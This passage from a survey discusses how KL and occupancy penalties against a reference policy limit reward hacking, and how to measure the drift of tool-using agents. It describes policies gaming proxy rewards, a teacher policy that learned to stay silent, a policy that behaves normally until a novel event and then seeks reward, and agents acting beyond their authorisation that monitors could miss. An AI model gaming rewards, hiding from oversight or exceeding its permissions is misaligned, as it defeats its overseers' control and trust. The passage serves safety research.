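Giving the chatbot tools doesn't by itself restore the distinction. If researchers define an agent's situation as its complete transcript, each situation still has only one history. The tools' responses may be random, but their probabilities are the same for both agents after the same actions, so those probabilities cancel in the log ratio. Occupancy gives a different measure only when many transcripts lead to the same situation, such as the same files on a disk. It then groups transcripts by outcome instead of by meaning.

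### How good the reference has to be

Any limit on distance from a reference policy also limits improvement over it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, object that if the reference performs poorly, a strong penalty on distance keeps the new policy's performance near that level, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy reward. They note that Laidlaw and colleagues used fairly good reference policies.

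Both problems can occur at once. Suppose the reference policy earns a proxy reward of 0, a good policy earns 2 at a distance of 4 from the reference, and a hacking policy earns 10 at a distance of 6. The good policy beats the reference only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 2/4, or 0.5. It beats the hacking policy only if the penalty is above (10 − 2)/(6 − 4), or 4, so no penalty makes it the best of the three.

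In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) checked four grid worlds for a workable occupancy penalty, based on either KL or √χ². They compared a safe reference policy, a hacking policy and a policy trained on the true reward, with ten training runs in each world. In one world, a workable penalty never existed. In the others, it existed in anywhere from none to all of the runs, depending on the divergence and on how random the policies were. The test ranks only these three fixed policies, so penalised training might still find a fourth that is both safe and better than the reference.

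Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead repair the reward. They train a policy on the proxy, ask which of its runs are better or worse than runs of the reference policy, learn a correction to the proxy from the answers, and repeat. The correction mostly lowers rewards that were too high. The reference policy is used only for comparison, so it need not be good, and the method still matched or beat every alternative when the reference policy acted at random. The method beat the reference policy every time in Laidlaw and colleagues' four environments, where only the tomato world was given a harder layout. However, the answers came from a simulation based on the true reward, not from people. On the insulin task, optimising the repaired reward for longer eventually made the policy worse.

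The objection is strongest when the goal is performance. When the goal is safety, a reference policy can be mediocre at the task as long as it avoids the harm in question, and a developer may accept mediocre results in exchange for a bound on harm. The alternatives also depend on trusted inputs. Repairing the reward requires reliable judgements of whole runs, and Opryshko and colleagues' method, which screens each new experience before the policy learns from it, starts from data that contains no hacking.

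### A learned imitator as the reference

In practice, the reference is usually a model that imitates people. As described earlier, Cohen and colleagues' teacher policy learned to say nothing while staying within 20 nats of such a model. Their theory explains why this is possible.

Suppose some hypothesis about human behaviour fits all the data so far. A second hypothesis, that people will act the same way until some event that has never happened before and then do whatever earns the most reward, fits equally well. An ideal imitator gives less credence to hypotheses that take longer to describe, but it can't rule this one out. If the second description is 20 bits longer, its credence is at least 2^(−20), or about a millionth, of the first's. A policy can therefore wait for the event and then follow the second hypothesis, and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be about 20 · ln 2,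 or 13.9 nats, however long it goes on acting in a way no person would.

The teacher's use of its KL budget followed the same pattern. The 20-nat policy used some for its first few silences and some for a one-time switch from double to single line spacing, which left room for more turns and so for more reward. The 10-nat budget was too small for that switch, or for enough silence to make the student reliably silent too. GPT-3.5 judged the reference model's transcripts more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat policy's in 96% of comparisons, and than the 10-nat policy's in 71%. Cohen and colleagues had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it either stopped the policy from learning or had no effect once the policy found a good enough trick.

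Silence is a mild failure, and Cohen and colleagues concede that their models were too weak to test the theory fully. Counting situations would have easily revealed the silence. Researchers could measure the share of turns in which a teacher says nothing without token probabilities, and compare it directly with transcripts of real lessons. But they would have to think of counting silence beforehand, or use an embedding that separates it from ordinary teaching.

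Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. With high probability, it never gives an action a higher probability than the human demonstrator does, so any limit on a policy's KL from the imitator also holds for its KL from the demonstrator. The imitator asks for help less often over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

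### Comparing agents that use tools

Researchers must first decide what counts as a situation to estimate occupancy for an agent on a real computer. A complete record of every file would almost never repeat, so almost no two runs would share a situation. Researchers can instead embed the record, classify it ("tests pass", "customer data exposed"), or log chosen effects, such as which files changed and who received a message. They can then compare people and agents on the same tasks, using the distances and rates from earlier sections.

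Most attempts so far compare actions. *Agent Drift* (2026) combines 12 measures of how an agent's behaviour changes over time, including the similarity between embeddings of its outputs, how often it calls each tool, the edit distance between sequences of calls, and the KL divergence between the values it passes to each tool. An agent that deletes the wrong folder calls the same tool at the same point as one that deletes the right folder. Of these four measures, only the KL divergence would be likely to differ, and a single bad value would barely change it.

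*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) comes closer to measuring situations. It uses features of a coding agent's code changes to track how far the agent's work is from a set of known solutions. As with an embedding, the features determine which differences count, so code could be close to a correct solution but still have a security hole.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) has a real human baseline. It recorded people's actions and screens in much the same way as agents' and turned both into comparable workflows. But a quarter of the human activities involved AI tools, so this baseline, too, includes work that people did not produce alone.

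Classifiers can label what an agent did more directly, but some labels are too unreliable to use. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) had three language models judge 600 runs in which agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. The judges labelled 85.4% of the first violations as steps that advanced the task, with no sign of a simple error. When they labelled the reasons for failure, their agreement was only 0.085, barely above chance, so a distance built on those reasons would be mostly noise. Using a log of which files or accounts the agent touched would avoid having to judge its motives.

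Running many agents to compare them takes a lot of compute. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) instead collects a set of runs once and has each agent's model assign a probability to every recorded action. Each model's log probabilities, minus their average, form a vector, and the distance between two models' vectors estimates the KL between their runs. For 28 pairs of models in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the ranking by this distance correlated at 0.95 with the ranking by measured KL. However, the estimates were typically 7.5 times too high, and 74 times too high in a version that summed each run's log probabilities first.

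The same vectors predicted how often 100 models would succeed at new ALFWorld tasks with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for model size. On a set of web tasks, the same prediction method had a correlation of only 0.28, compared with 0.64 for size. Vectors computed in one environment may therefore be a poor guide to performance in another.

Fujikawa and colleagues' method can't include people, because they don't supply token probabilities. It also scores every agent only in recorded situations, which may differ from those the agent would create itself, and the possible error from this mismatch grows with the length of the runs. An agent that behaves dangerously only in situations it creates itself could look normal on the map.

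How researchers choose runs matters as much as how they describe them. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gathered 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks, discarded those with fewer than five steps, and sampled at most 30 from each group, balancing successes and failures where it could. These choices suit a study of agents' styles, but the sample no longer shows how often each situation occurs, and 30 runs per group are too few to catch rare failures.

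Long runs don't make up for a small number of runs, because the steps within a run depend on one another. In the file-reading example, 5,000 steps come from only five tasks. An agent that destroyed the data in 10% of tasks, ten times the human rate, would still have a 59% chance of completing all five with the data intact.
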